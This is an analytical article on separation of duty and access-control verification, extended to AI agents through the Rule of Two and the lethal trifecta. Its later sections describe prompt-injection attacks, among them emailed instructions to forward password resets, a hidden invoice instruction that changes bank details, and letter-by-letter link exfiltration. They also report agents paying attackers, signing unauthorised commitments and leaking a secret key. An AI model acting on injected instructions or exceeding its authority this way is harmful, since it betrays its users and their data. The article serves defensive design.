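| Approach | When somebody gains a role | When the roles themselves change | The slow part depends on |
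| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check users directly | Safety check | Safety check | Users and roles |
| Verify exclusions | Count that person's roles | Enforcement verification | Roles |
| Generate exclusions | Count that person's roles | Generate new exclusions | Roles |

People change roles far more often than roles change permissions, which favours the two approaches that use exclusions. With 500 exclusions, checking each of the bank's 160 daily changes would take 500 counts, and checking all 40,000 users would take only 20 million counts.

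The bank has to repeat the verification only when a role gains one of the policy's permissions or when somebody removes a pair from the role hierarchy. Li and colleagues agree about permissions, but they say the bank must repeat it after adding a pair rather than removing one. Adding a pair cannot stop exclusions from enforcing a policy, because any group that could violate the policy under the new hierarchy could already have done so under the old one by joining all the same roles directly. The new pair may still put existing users in breach of an exclusion, so the bank should repeat the fast test.

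Removing a pair from the role hierarchy is the dangerous change, because a role can lose an exclusion it inherited. In the purchasing department, the Treasurer role carries the payment permission and is senior to Finance. A quality inspector cannot become Treasurer, because every Treasurer is a member of Finance and Finance excludes Quality. If an administrator removes the pair that links Treasurer to Finance, no exclusion applies to Treasurer any more, and the inspector can join it, order goods and pay for them. The bank therefore needs to repeat the verification after removing a hierarchy pair and after removing or loosening an exclusion.

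Exclusions that the bank generates with Li and colleagues' method do not have this problem, because the method never uses the hierarchy and would produce a separate exclusion between Quality and Treasurer. Chen and Li's tool uses the hierarchy to drop constraints that seem redundant, so its output could fail in the same way.

Li and colleagues also expect verification to be faster than the safety check in practice, because most organisations have many more users than roles. This argument is weaker, because the number of roles determines the length of the input, but verification has to search combinations of roles. Suppose each of the 13 permissions for a loan is granted by ten of the bank's roles, and no one person may hold all 13. The safety check has to cover 40,000 people, while verification has to rule out 10¹³ ways of choosing one role for each permission. Verification is practical only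 if a solver can eliminate most of these together.

Generating precise constraints could be even worse in this case, because the method would have to list up to 10¹³ sets of roles. Keeping just two of the permissions apart is stricter, but would take only 100 pairwise exclusions.

Li and colleagues prefer constraint generation, though they say a firmer comparison would need data from real systems. On the figures above, direct checks look better for a bank whose tasks need up to about 20 permissions. The checks are fast enough to run, overnight if necessary, and they don't forbid any safe assignment. Exclusions make more sense for tasks that need more permissions, or where the bank's software supports nothing else.

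### Are hard cases rare?

The coNP-completeness proofs don't show how often hard inputs arise in practice. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Lance Fortnow treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, because good tools can often solve or approximate the instances people encounter.

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for one variable and follows the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a new clause that rules out that combination. One such clause can eliminate a huge number of untried assignments.

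The bank's formulas would be small for these solvers. Each hypothetical person adds one variable per role. Checking a four-person policy means testing what three people could do together, which takes 3,900 variables. Many of these are unnecessary, because a role matters only if it carries one of the policy's permissions or is junior to a role that does. With 13 permissions and ten roles for each, at most 130 roles and their juniors matter.

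Even a small formula can be hard to solve. Suppose a policy requires k people for k permissions, each permission has its own role, and all k roles exclude one another. The exclusions enforce the policy, since k−1 people cannot fill k roles if nobody may hold two. The formula for this check expresses the pigeonhole principle, that k pigeons cannot fit into k−1 holes if each hole holds only one. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that any proof of it by resolution, the kind of reasoning CDCL solvers use, is exponentially long. A basic solver can therefore get stuck on a policy that a person would verify quickly.

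This hardly matters when k is 3 or 4, because the formula is small. For larger k, the administrator can write the formula so that the first of the mutually exclusive roles goes to the first hypothetical person, the second to the second, and so on, because the people are interchangeable. The solver then reaches a contradiction at the last role without guessing.

Few measurements cover access control itself. Crampton, Eiben and colleagues (2021), in *Valued Authorization Policy Existence Problem*, tested a solver for mixed integer programming, which looks for the best solution to a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. They used it to assign people to the steps of a task so that the assignment would survive the loss of any few users. An encoding based on "user profiles" was usually much faster to solve than a straightforward one, and its running time grew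 roughly as their theory predicted. The researchers built the benchmark problems themselves, and the solver was looking for one good assignment, whereas verification has to rule out every bad one. Still, the results suggest that the choice of encoding can greatly affect running time.

Amazon's cloud service also uses solvers to check access policies. Its tool Zelkova translates policies into logical formulas and can determine, for example, whether any outsider could read a customer's files. Like enforcement verification, Zelkova's analysis covers every possible case, but each case is a single request under a fixed policy. The tool therefore does not have to check which roles somebody might collect over time or what several people could do together. Its success is encouraging for solvers, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform on exclusion constraints.

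Many cloud policies are attribute-based, meaning they grant access according to facts such as a person's department or location. Verifying such policies can be hard even without exclusions. If a rule may combine attributes with "and", "or" and "not", then checking whether some combination of attributes satisfies it is SAT itself.

If a solver finds a violation, the administrator can check it quickly and repair the constraints. If the solver runs out of time, the administrator still doesn't know whether the exclusions work and should not treat the policy as verified. The bank could then use stricter exclusions that are easy to verify, or check its users directly. Occasional hard cases therefore inconvenience the bank but need not make it less safe.

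### Small tasks in large organisations

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in time

f(n) × a fixed power of the input size,

where n is a number that is usually small, called the parameter, and f can grow as fast as it likes. The table method for the safety check is an example, with the number of permissions as its parameter. Trying every group of k−1 users does not qualify with k as the parameter, because the power is not fixed.

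Bergé and colleagues study a related problem, called the authorization policy existence problem. An organisation has a list of which users may be given access to which resources, and a set of constraints, for example that nobody may have access to both of two particular resources. The problem is to decide whether the organisation can choose authorizations from the list so that every resource has at least one user and every constraint holds. With 40,000 users and four resources, there are up to 2^160,000 possible choices.

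Bergé and colleagues reduce this number by grouping users into families whose members are allowed exactly the same resources by the list. There are at most 2ⁿ families for n resources, and ordinary separation constraints do not depend on which member of a family has the access. If every constraint forbids two resources from sharing a user, one user per resource is enough, so the computer needs at most n users from each family. For four resources, that is at most 64 of the bank's 40,000 users.

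This proves that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, but it does not make it easy. There are 2²⁵⁶ ways, or about 10⁷⁷, to give 64 users access to four resources, which is too many to try. For this kind of constraint, Bergé and colleagues point to a much faster method, whose running time is 2ⁿ times a polynomial, where n is the number of resources. With four resources, 2ⁿ is only 16.

The same method can verify exclusion constraints when each permission has its own role, there is no hierarchy and all the exclusions are pairwise. The roles are treated as the resources, and k−1 hypothetical people are allowed to have any of them. A valid choice exists exactly when these people could together fill every role without breaking an exclusion, and so violate the policy. For the 13 permissions of the loan process, verification would take 8,192 times a polynomial number of steps, whatever k is.

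When several roles carry each permission, a method like this probably does not exist, even for policies about one person. The reason is a connection to the clique problem. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. To translate this into verification:

1. Create a permission for each of the 300 places in the group.
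2. For each place and each Facebook user, create a role that carries the permission for that place.
3. Make two roles for different places exclude each other unless they belong to two users who are friends.

To hold all 300 permissions, a person needs a role for every place, and the exclusions allow this only if the 300 chosen users are all friends. So the exclusions enforce the one-person policy exactly when no group of 300 users are all friends. A fixed-parameter method for verification, with the number of permissions as its parameter, would therefore also give a fixed-parameter method for clique. Crampton and colleagues explain in their 2021 paper that clique is complete for W[1], a class that researchers regard as the fixed-parameter counterpart of NP.

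So even for tasks with few permissions, verification probably cannot scale as well as the safety check does.

Results on existence do not always carry over to separation policies. Bergé and colleagues represent the rule that a task must need at least k people by requiring that at least k people each hold at least one of the task's permissions. This requirement is too weak. The purchasing department's original assignment met it for k = 3, since Alice, Bob and Carl each held at least one of the four permissions, but Alice and Bob could complete a purchase without Carl. The two rules always agree if each permission has exactly one holder.

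In a workflow, the organisation assigns exactly one person to each step of a particular task. For the 13-step loan process, the bank could choose any of 40,000 people for each step, which gives about 10⁶⁰ plans. *Valued Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2015) uses a method that starts with patterns. A pattern records which steps the same person performs, without naming the person. There are 27,644,437 patterns for 13 steps. A computer can discard those that break a separation rule. For each remaining pattern, it can then look for a different authorised person for each group of steps, which takes polynomial time. This would suit a bank that uses a history of each loan to enforce separation, since the bank has to know whether somebody can still finish the process.

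When no valid assignment exists, perhaps because too many people are on holiday, the method in Crampton and colleagues' 2021 paper finds the least bad assignment. Each breach carries a penalty, and the computer minimises the total. The bank might set a penalty of 1 for letting an unapproved colleague check a loan application and 10 for letting one person both check and approve it. The best assignment would then use the unapproved colleague if that avoided the more serious breach. The researchers prove that this problem is also fixed-parameter tractable in the number of resources, provided that the constraints do not depend on users' identities and that some best solution needs only a limited number of authorisations.

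### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Several claims that these methods were close to the best possible assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. ETH states that, for some constant c > 0, every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cv) steps in the worst case, where v is the number of variables. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which rules out polynomial time for 3-SAT but allows running times between polynomial and exponential.

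In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms also count the solutions, and both results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an elementary 18-page proof.

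For any fixed limit on the length of clauses, OpenAI's algorithm takes a polynomial number of steps multiplied by

2^(O(v × log log v / √(log v))).

The exponent grows more slowly than v, so no constant c can work. But the improvement appears very slowly. If we ignore the constant hidden by the O and take logarithms to base 2, the factor log log v / √(log v) equals 1 when v is 65,536 and doesn't fall to a half until v reaches 2²⁵⁶, about 10⁷⁷.

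Szeider calculates that even the version with the best bound remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so it would not speed up solving the bank's 3,900-variable formula. Some researchers have discussed whether a variant could help with real SAT problems, but Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it "will never beat" CDCL.

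In theory, the algorithm applies to enforcement verification. If there are fixed limits on k, on the number of roles that carry each permission and on the size of the exclusions, the clauses in the verification formula have limited length, so the time to verify the exclusions is less than exponential in the number of roles. The refutation does not give a similar result for every NP problem. As Computational Complexity explains, translating a problem such as the travelling salesman into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the gain disappears.

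Results that assumed ETH lose their support, but they may still be true:

| Result | Did it assume ETH? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The safety check is coNP-complete | No | Proved |
| Enforcement verification is coNP-complete | No | Proved |
| The table method for the safety check is close to the best possible | Yes | Open |
| Workflow assignment needs about 2^(n log n) steps in the worst case | Yes | Open |
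| Finding a clique of size n among N people takes about N^n steps in the worst case | Yes | Open |

Through the translation from cliques, the last result would also have meant that trying every choice of roles was close to the best possible verification method when the number of permissions is small. With ETH refuted, a much faster method may exist, though nobody has found one. The refutation also removes one argument that W[1] problems have no fixed-parameter methods, which ETH would have implied, but it does not provide such a method for clique or for verification.

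P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Computational Complexity discussed it. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He adds that the answer might make little difference in practice. If P = NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use, and if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers could still work well on the problems people need to solve.

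## The Agents Rule of Two: limiting which tools one AI agent may hold

Organisations can also apply separation of duty to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses software tools, for example to read email, query a database or make a payment. Its main weakness is prompt injection. A language model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions in other text it reads, so anyone who can supply that text may be able to direct the agent.

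The software developer who coined that term, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

An agent that manages someone's inbox can easily have all three. An attacker could email it instructions to forward the user's password reset messages and then delete them. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the combination entirely, because nobody knows how to block such instructions reliably.

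Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) made this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a bank balance. A new session starts with a fresh context window, which no longer contains what the model read before. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not act autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should approve its actions.

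Property C covers more than data theft. Willison welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), because an injected instruction can also do damage without sending anything out. For the same reason, Willison later objected to calling the combination of A and C safe. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) illustrates the problem with an experiment on a small model, gpt-4o-mini, in simulated banking and office-chat tasks. Giving the agent only the tools that each task needed cut successful attacks from 48% to 7%. In about half of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent paid the attacker using the payment tool it had been given to pay a bill. Such an attack requires untrusted text and the ability to make payments, but no theft of private data. Meta presents its rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection and as a supplement to least privilege.

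### Agents as users, tools as roles

The rule fits the formal model if each property counts as a permission:

| Formal model | AI agents |
| --- | --- |
| User | An agent, within one session |
| Role | A tool |
| Permission | Property A, B or C |
| Exclusion constraint | A ban on one agent holding certain tools together |

The separation policy is then

ssod⟨{A, B, C}, 2⟩,

with k = 2 and n = 3. The "two" in the rule's name is the number of properties an agent may have, whereas k = 2 means that no single agent may have all three.

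One tool can carry several properties. A tool that reads a whole inbox carries A and B, because it exposes the agent to messages from strangers as well as private ones. Willison describes a GitHub tool that carried all three, since it could read public issues that anyone can write, access private code repositories, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. No exclusion can make such a tool safe, just as none could fix Holiday Cover in the payments office.

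### Verifying the rule for 200 tools

Suppose a company offers its agents 200 tools, of which 60 have property A, 80 have B and 50 have C. For simplicity, assume no tool has more than one of these properties.

To test one agent, a computer combines the properties of its tools and checks whether all three are present. Testing an agent with all 200 tools takes only 200 steps.

If the company relies on exclusions instead, it has to verify them. As with roles, they enforce the policy exactly when they forbid every triple made up of one tool with A, one with B and one with C. There are only

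60 × 80 × 50 = 240,000

triples. If all the exclusions are pairwise, each triple takes three lookups, and a computer that does a million lookups a second finishes in under a second. If some tools carry two or three properties, the same tool can fill several places in a triple, but the company still has at most 240,000 to examine.

The simplest way to pass this test is to keep two of the properties apart completely. Each choice rules out one of the agents that Meta gives as examples of following the rule:

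| Properties kept apart | Pairwise exclusions | Agent it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 4,800 | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details |
| A and C | 3,000 | A research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms |
| B and C | 4,000 | A coding agent that changes internal systems and reads only trusted data |

Keeping A and C apart takes the fewest exclusions and also answers Willison's objection. If an administrator forgets one of the 3,000 exclusions, such as the one between web search and sending email, verification finds 80 forbidden combinations that agents could hold, one for each tool with access to private data.

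To allow all three kinds of agent, the company would need 240,000 constraints, each forbidding one triple of tools. The company would do better to drop the exclusions and check each agent's properties whenever somebody grants it a tool.

Some proposals for company agents make certain tools mutually exclusive. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) defines 15 permissions for a fictional software company, most of them for reading from or writing to one service. An agent with database_read may not also have email_send_external or http_request. These two exclusions are meant to prevent the lethal trifecta, but they aren't enough, because an agent could still hold email_read and email_send_external, which together give it private messages, text from strangers and a way to send data out.

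Noyan's design has other layers that might stop this. One limits each department's agents to certain permissions, and another predicts which permissions the current task needs. Noyan calls the exclusions "deterministic but coarse" and does not test the complete design.

Noyan also suggests having a language model read the company's policy and list the combinations that normal work requires, so that the system can flag or refuse all others. If the system refuses them, verification becomes easy, because a computer only has to merge the properties of each combination on the list.

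### Long lists of permissions

Verification is fast in this example because the Rule of Two lists only three permissions.

Suppose instead that the company wants to prevent any one agent from carrying out all 15 steps of a software release, from writing the code to deploying it. Each step has its own ten interchangeable tools. This makes 150 tools, fewer than before, but there are now 10¹⁵ ways to choose one for each step. At a million choices a second, trying them all would take about 32 years.

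| Question | Rule of Two, 200 tools | Release policy, 150 tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does this agent break the policy now? | Merge the properties of its tools | Merge the permissions of its tools |
| Could any permitted set of tools break it? | At most 240,000 choices | Up to 10¹⁵ choices |

A SAT solver might still check the release policy quickly. But Li and colleagues proved that this kind of problem is coNP-complete, and even three tools for each step would make it hard in general.

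Interchangeable tools are common because of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to language models. Willison complains that it encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and no single vendor can check the result. The company can avoid the hard question if one program tracks every grant and tests the agent's complete set of tools each time. Meta suggests something similar for MCP: tools would declare their Rule of Two properties, and the software could then allow a call, refuse it or ask for approval.

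### Tools with the wrong labels

All of these checks work only if the company knows which properties each tool has. MCP lets a tool's developer label it, for example as read-only. But *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) notes that, under the MCP specification, such labels "should be considered untrusted" unless they come from a trusted server.

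A tool's developer may also overlook a property, as in a case Willison reported in July 2026. Anthropic had restricted the tool that Claude uses to read web pages, so that a malicious page couldn't make it send data to an address the attacker chose. Ayush Paul found that the tool would still follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul set up a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and instructions for the model to spell out its user's name by following the links. Paul could read the name from the pages the tool requested, and extracted the user's home city and employer the same way. A tool that seemed only to read could therefore communicate externally. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

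In the 200-tool example, suppose one tool labelled B also carries C. Any agent that holds this tool and one of the 60 tools that carry A has all three properties. If the exclusions allow that pair, verification would miss the problem because the computer checks only the labels.

Deriving the labels from the tools' code would be more reliable. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that analyses a tool's code and lists its effects, such as writing files or using the network. It can detect a file-writing tool that also sends usage statistics over the network without mentioning this in its description. The prototype works on tools written in Rust. It can't analyse what happens inside the shell commands, databases or web services that a tool calls, so it has to assume the worst about them.

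Inspecting the code is not enough to determine whether an agent has property A, because that depends on who wrote the data the agent reads. In one of Meta's examples, an email agent reads only messages from trusted senders and so does not have property A. The company could treat "read mail from trusted senders" and "read all mail" as separate tools with different labels.

### Sessions and teams of agents

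Meta's rule applies within a session. Such limits are weak for employees, because one person can remember a plan and spread the task over several sessions. The limit is stronger for an agent, because a fresh context window removes the attacker's text.

The protection fails if untrusted text survives in another form. An agent might read a malicious email in one session and save a summary to a file. If it opens that file in a later session where it can access private data and send messages, the attacker's instructions could take effect. To prevent this, the company has to treat anything an agent writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted too.

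Removing a tool during a session doesn't always remove the property it gave the agent. If the agent loses its web browser, the pages it has already read stay in its context, so it still has property A. Similarly, Bob in the purchasing department kept the benefit of his order after he lost permission to place orders.

Meta allows an agent to change properties during a session if the change breaks an attack path. For example, an agent could browse the internet with A and C, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. It would have had all three properties over the session, but could never have sent out what it found in those systems. A static exclusion would forbid this harmless sequence, so the system needs to track what the agent has already read.

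Several agents can also break the rule together. Alhindi built a team of five agents to handle a small firm's supplier payments. The email agent has only property A. The invoice, approval, payment and coordinator agents each have B and C, so every agent follows the rule. But the email agent passes text to the invoice agent, which passes text to the coordinator and writes notes that the approval and payment agents can read.

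Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice with a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the instruction reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account seven times. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the instruction never reached an agent.

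To detect this problem, Alhindi draws a graph of which agents can pass text to which others. The team breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent that has property C. A computer can check this quickly by following the links between agents, as long as the team is fixed in advance. Agents that create other agents while they work would change the graph. Raising k to 3 would not be a good way to detect the problem, because the policy would then forbid any two agents from having all three properties between them, even if they never exchange text.

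### Combinations that are only sometimes harmful

Adam and colleagues object to fixed rules more generally. In their example, a developer asks a coding agent to copy a configuration file from another project, and later to publish the new project on GitHub. If the file contains a secret key, the agent publishes the key too, as Claude 4.5 Haiku did in one of their sessions. The user asked for both actions, and the combination is harmless when the file contains no secret.

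The Rule of Two allows this agent because it has only B and C, and everything it reads comes from a trusted source. Meta says the rule isn't meant to prevent agents' mistakes. Making the two tools mutually exclusive would prevent the leak but also stop the agent from publishing harmless files. Adam and colleagues argue that a fixed policy can prevent such leaks only through blanket restrictions, such as cutting off network access, which users would soon disable.

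They compared four kinds of protection in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version:

| Protection | Harmful versions blocked | Harmless versions allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| One fixed policy for all tools | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a new policy for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The last method, which the researchers designed themselves, makes the right decision in every case, but they assumed that something else would supply the correct policy for each call. The experiment therefore shows that software can enforce such policies but does not test whether it can choose them.

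OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example where the right policy depends on the task. An agent that processes invoices notices the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to its current task and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

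Meta, too, calls for human approval when an agent needs all three properties, but people often approve actions they should refuse. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent, Claude Code, and each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. Anthropic calculated that Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most of these requests with automatic decisions, would have blocked 89% of the commands.

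In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. Meta intended its rule to apply only until models could reliably detect and refuse such attacks, and this result suggests they are getting closer to doing so. Willison wants more independent tests, and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack that uses one software package's instructions to get the agent to run a second, malicious package.

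Blanket restrictions still suit some users. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests to make it harder for an attacker to extract data. This restricts property C regardless of what the model has read. OpenAI's head of security described it as a tool for people at elevated risk, for whom the protection is worth the loss of features.

A fixed rule works well for combinations that no legitimate task needs, because it doesn't depend on anyone judging the context correctly. For combinations that are useful on most days, Adam and colleagues are right that whether to allow them has to depend on the particular call.

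### Separate tools for reading and writing

In July 2026 Microsoft recommended using different roles or tools for reading and writing when an agent both investigates problems and fixes them. In its example, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role and later wants it to fix the problems it finds. The team grants more access than the agent needs instead of designing a new role, and never reviews that access. Microsoft also advised checking an agent's combined permissions, because several "reasonable" roles can together allow something harmful.

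The GitHub tool that had all three properties could be split this way into one tool for reading public issues, one for reading private code and one for publishing changes. An agent that holds all three tools is no safer than before, but the company can now forbid that combination without banning GitHub altogether.

Microsoft also suggests giving an agent write access only while a task requires it. This limits how long a mistake or an attack can do damage, but it doesn't remove untrusted text from the agent's context. If the agent has read a malicious page and has access to private data, temporary write access gives it all three of the rule's properties. Starting a new session for the write step would be safer if the new session receives only a few checked fields from the first, as in Alhindi's repaired payments team.

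Separating reading from writing would not prevent the leak that Adam and colleagues describe. The command that publishes a project on GitHub has to read the project's files to send them, so the company can't divide it into a reading tool and a writing tool. Requiring extra approval for exports, as Microsoft advises, could still catch the leak if the approver notices the key.

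## Tools that combine into new capabilities: a hypergraph model

Software tools often violate Li and colleagues' assumption that holding some permissions never yields another. An agent that can read customers' personal data and write replies can also leak the data in a reply, although nobody gave it a separate permission to do so.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, drops the assumption. The model consists of a list of capabilities, some of which an agent starts with, and a list of rules for combining them, such as

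{read personal data, write replies} → {leak personal data}.

Once the agent has all of a rule's inputs, the rule fires and the agent gains the rule's outputs. An arrow in an ordinary graph joins only two things, so it cannot represent a rule that needs two inputs together. A hypergraph is a graph whose links can join any number of things.

The capability closure of a set A, written cl(A), is the set of capabilities an agent can reach from A by applying the rules repeatedly. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains A and the outputs of every rule whose inputs it contains. The company lists some capabilities as forbidden, and A is safe if cl(A) includes none of them.

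Roles can be written as rules of the same form. In the purchasing department, every Treasurer is a member of Finance, and every member of Finance has the payment permission, which gives the rules {Treasurer} → {Finance} and {Finance} → {payment}. The policy that no person may both order and pay becomes {order, payment} → {violation}, where "violation" is forbidden.

### Computing the closure

Spera's running example is an agent that books a trip to Paris. It has 12 capabilities and eight rules:

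| Rule | Inputs | Outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | understand request | search flights, search hotels, check visa |
| 2 | user profile, search flights, search hotels | find best price |
| 3 | find best price, check visa | book flight |
| 4 | find best price | book hotel |
| 5 | book flight, book hotel | issue itinerary |
| 6 | book flight | arrange insurance |
| 7 | book hotel | recommend activities |
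| 8 | book flight, book hotel, arrange insurance | offer a discounted package |

Suppose the agent starts with "understand request" and "user profile". Rule 1 fires first, then rule 2, then rules 3 and 4 together, then rules 5, 6 and 7, and finally rule 8. The agent now has all 12 capabilities.

A computer can keep a count of each rule's missing inputs instead of rereading the whole table after each step. Whenever the agent gains a capability, the computer subtracts one from the count of every rule that needs it. When a count reaches zero, the agent gains that rule's outputs. The Paris example takes 14 subtractions, one for each input in the table.

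Spera gives the running time as O(n + mk) for n capabilities, m rules and at most k inputs per rule. Checking an agent against a company's 10,000 rules, each with up to five inputs, would take at most 50,000 subtractions.

The model assumes that an agent never loses a capability it has gained. Spera's *Safety as Computation* (2026) explains that if an administrator revokes one, the computer has to recalculate the closure from the remaining starting capabilities. Revoking "book flight" alone would change nothing in the Paris model, because rule 3 would restore it. The administrator would also have to disable the rule.

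### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

An agent that has only "understand request" can reach four of the 12 Paris capabilities, including the one it started with. An agent that has only "user profile" can reach nothing else. Together they can reach all 12. If the company forbids its agents to book flights, these two can break the rule only by working together.

Spera's proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden, and one rule, {u₁, u₂} → {f}. Then:

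- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

A company therefore cannot establish that a team is safe by checking each member separately. Separate checks would be enough if every rule had a single input, because anything the team could reach would then follow from one starting capability, and any agent with that capability could reach it alone.

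Spera presents this as the first formal proof for combinations of AI capabilities but acknowledges that the mathematical observation is not new. The rules are equivalent to Horn clauses, a form of if-then statement that logicians studied long before AI agents existed. The two-key lock behind separation of duty depends on the same fact.

Rules with more inputs can be split between agents in more ways. In a hotel-booking example from *Safety as Computation*, a booking needs a list of available hotels, the hotel's name, the day, the number of people and the length of the stay. One agent could have the first three and another the last two. Five inputs can be split between two agents in 2⁴ − 1 = 15 ways if each agent has at least one, and in every case the agents can book only together. Spera treats the completed booking as forbidden for this demonstration, although the assistant is meant to book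 hotels. Elsewhere the paper forbids only bookings made without confirmation.

The team check also assumes that the agents pool everything they have, so it may give false alarms for a team whose members cannot all communicate. Alhindi's graph of which agents pass text to which others would be more precise for such a team.

### Evidence from 900 sequences of tool calls

Spera examined 900 sequences of tool calls from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench, to find out how common joint dependencies are. At least one step needed several inputs together in 42.6% of the sequences (47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench).

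TaskBench supplies a graph of the dependencies in each task, which served as the labels. For ToolBench, an automated rule inferred the dependencies from the recorded calls. Annotators checked a 10% sample, and their agreement score was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A high score means the annotators were consistent, but it doesn't measure how many dependencies the rule missed or wrongly added. Spera says systematic errors remain possible and plans to repeat the study on two benchmarks with independent labels, but those results were still pending in the revised paper.

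The study also compared three ways of planning the calls. The baseline ran the steps as a fixed workflow. When results arrived at different times, it started a step without all its inputs in 38.2% of the cases with joint dependencies. A planner based on an ordinary graph did so in 21.4%. The hypergraph planner never did, because it is designed to wait for every input.

The number of cases behind the 38.2% is unclear. The paper describes the test set as 280 ToolBench sequences, but its percentages imply that only about 237 ToolBench sequences had joint dependencies at all.

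These are also planning errors rather than safety failures. Nobody showed that any of the 900 sequences reached something forbidden, and Spera does not claim that any did. The 42.6% figure is a good reason to doubt that tool permissions are opaque, but it does not measure how often combining tools is dangerous.

*Unsafe Only in Combination* tests dangerous combinations more directly, adapting existing security benchmarks into matched versions that isolate the extra risk when all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta occur together. The paper also introduces a defence that represents each unsafe combination as a link in a hypergraph and makes the smallest change that repairs an unsafe tool call. This defence cut the rate of successful attacks from 27.03% to 1.18%.

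*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports failures that need three components of a harness, the software around a language model that supplies things like its tools and memory. Each component and each pair was safe, but the three together were not. A pairwise exclusion could prevent such a failure only by forbidding a harmless pair. The six-role hierarchy had the same problem, and there too the solution was a constraint on all three roles together.

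### Recognising a minimal unsafe set

A set of capabilities is minimal unsafe if it is unsafe but removing any one member would make it safe. In the three-capability proof, {u₁, u₂} is such a set. These sets are exactly the combinations a company needs to prevent.

Spera claims that deciding whether a given set B is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete. But the definition leads directly to a fast method:

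1. Compute cl(B) and check that it contains something forbidden.
2. For each member b, compute the closure of B without b and check that it contains nothing forbidden.

Removing members one at a time is enough, because a subset can never reach more than the set containing it. The method therefore takes |B| + 1 closure computations, where |B| is the number of members, or 21 for a set of 20 tools. The problem is in P, so it can be coNP-complete only if P = NP.

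The hardness proof starts from the wrong problem, that of recognising a minimal transversal, which is a set that includes someone from each of several groups and has no unnecessary members. An example is a committee with at least one person from each department, from which nobody could resign without leaving a department unrepresented. One can check such a committee quickly by removing each member in turn, although the paper cites earlier work for the claim that the problem is coNP-complete. Translating this easy problem into another one does not show that the other is hard.

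The same proof nearly gives the fast method. It shows that the problem is in coNP because a "no" answer has short evidence, either that B is safe or that B is still unsafe after some member b is removed. There are only |B| choices of b, so a computer can try them all.

Spera's revised version of 19 March 2026 keeps the claim. *Safety as Computation*, from three days later, also describes minimal unsafe sets but neither repeats nor corrects the claim.

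Another theorem in *Safety is Non-Compositional* fails on the paper's own examples. According to the theorem, adding a capability to a larger set never unlocks more than adding it to a smaller one. In the Paris example, adding "user profile" to an empty set gains one capability, but adding it to "understand request" gains eight. The theorem was meant to guarantee that an agent could always add the capability that unlocks the most and get at least 63% of the best possible gain. This guarantee fails too, because a greedy choice can miss a pair of tools that are valuable only together. *Safety as Computation* still relies on the theorem for the same guarantee. The closure algorithm and the three-capability proof do not depend on either mistake.

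### The questions that are hard

It is easy to check whether one set of tools is safe, and to find one minimal unsafe set. A computer can start with any unsafe set and try removing each tool in turn, putting it back if the remaining tools are safe without it. The problem becomes hard when a company wants to find all the minimal unsafe sets, find the smallest one, or guarantee that every set its rules permit is safe.

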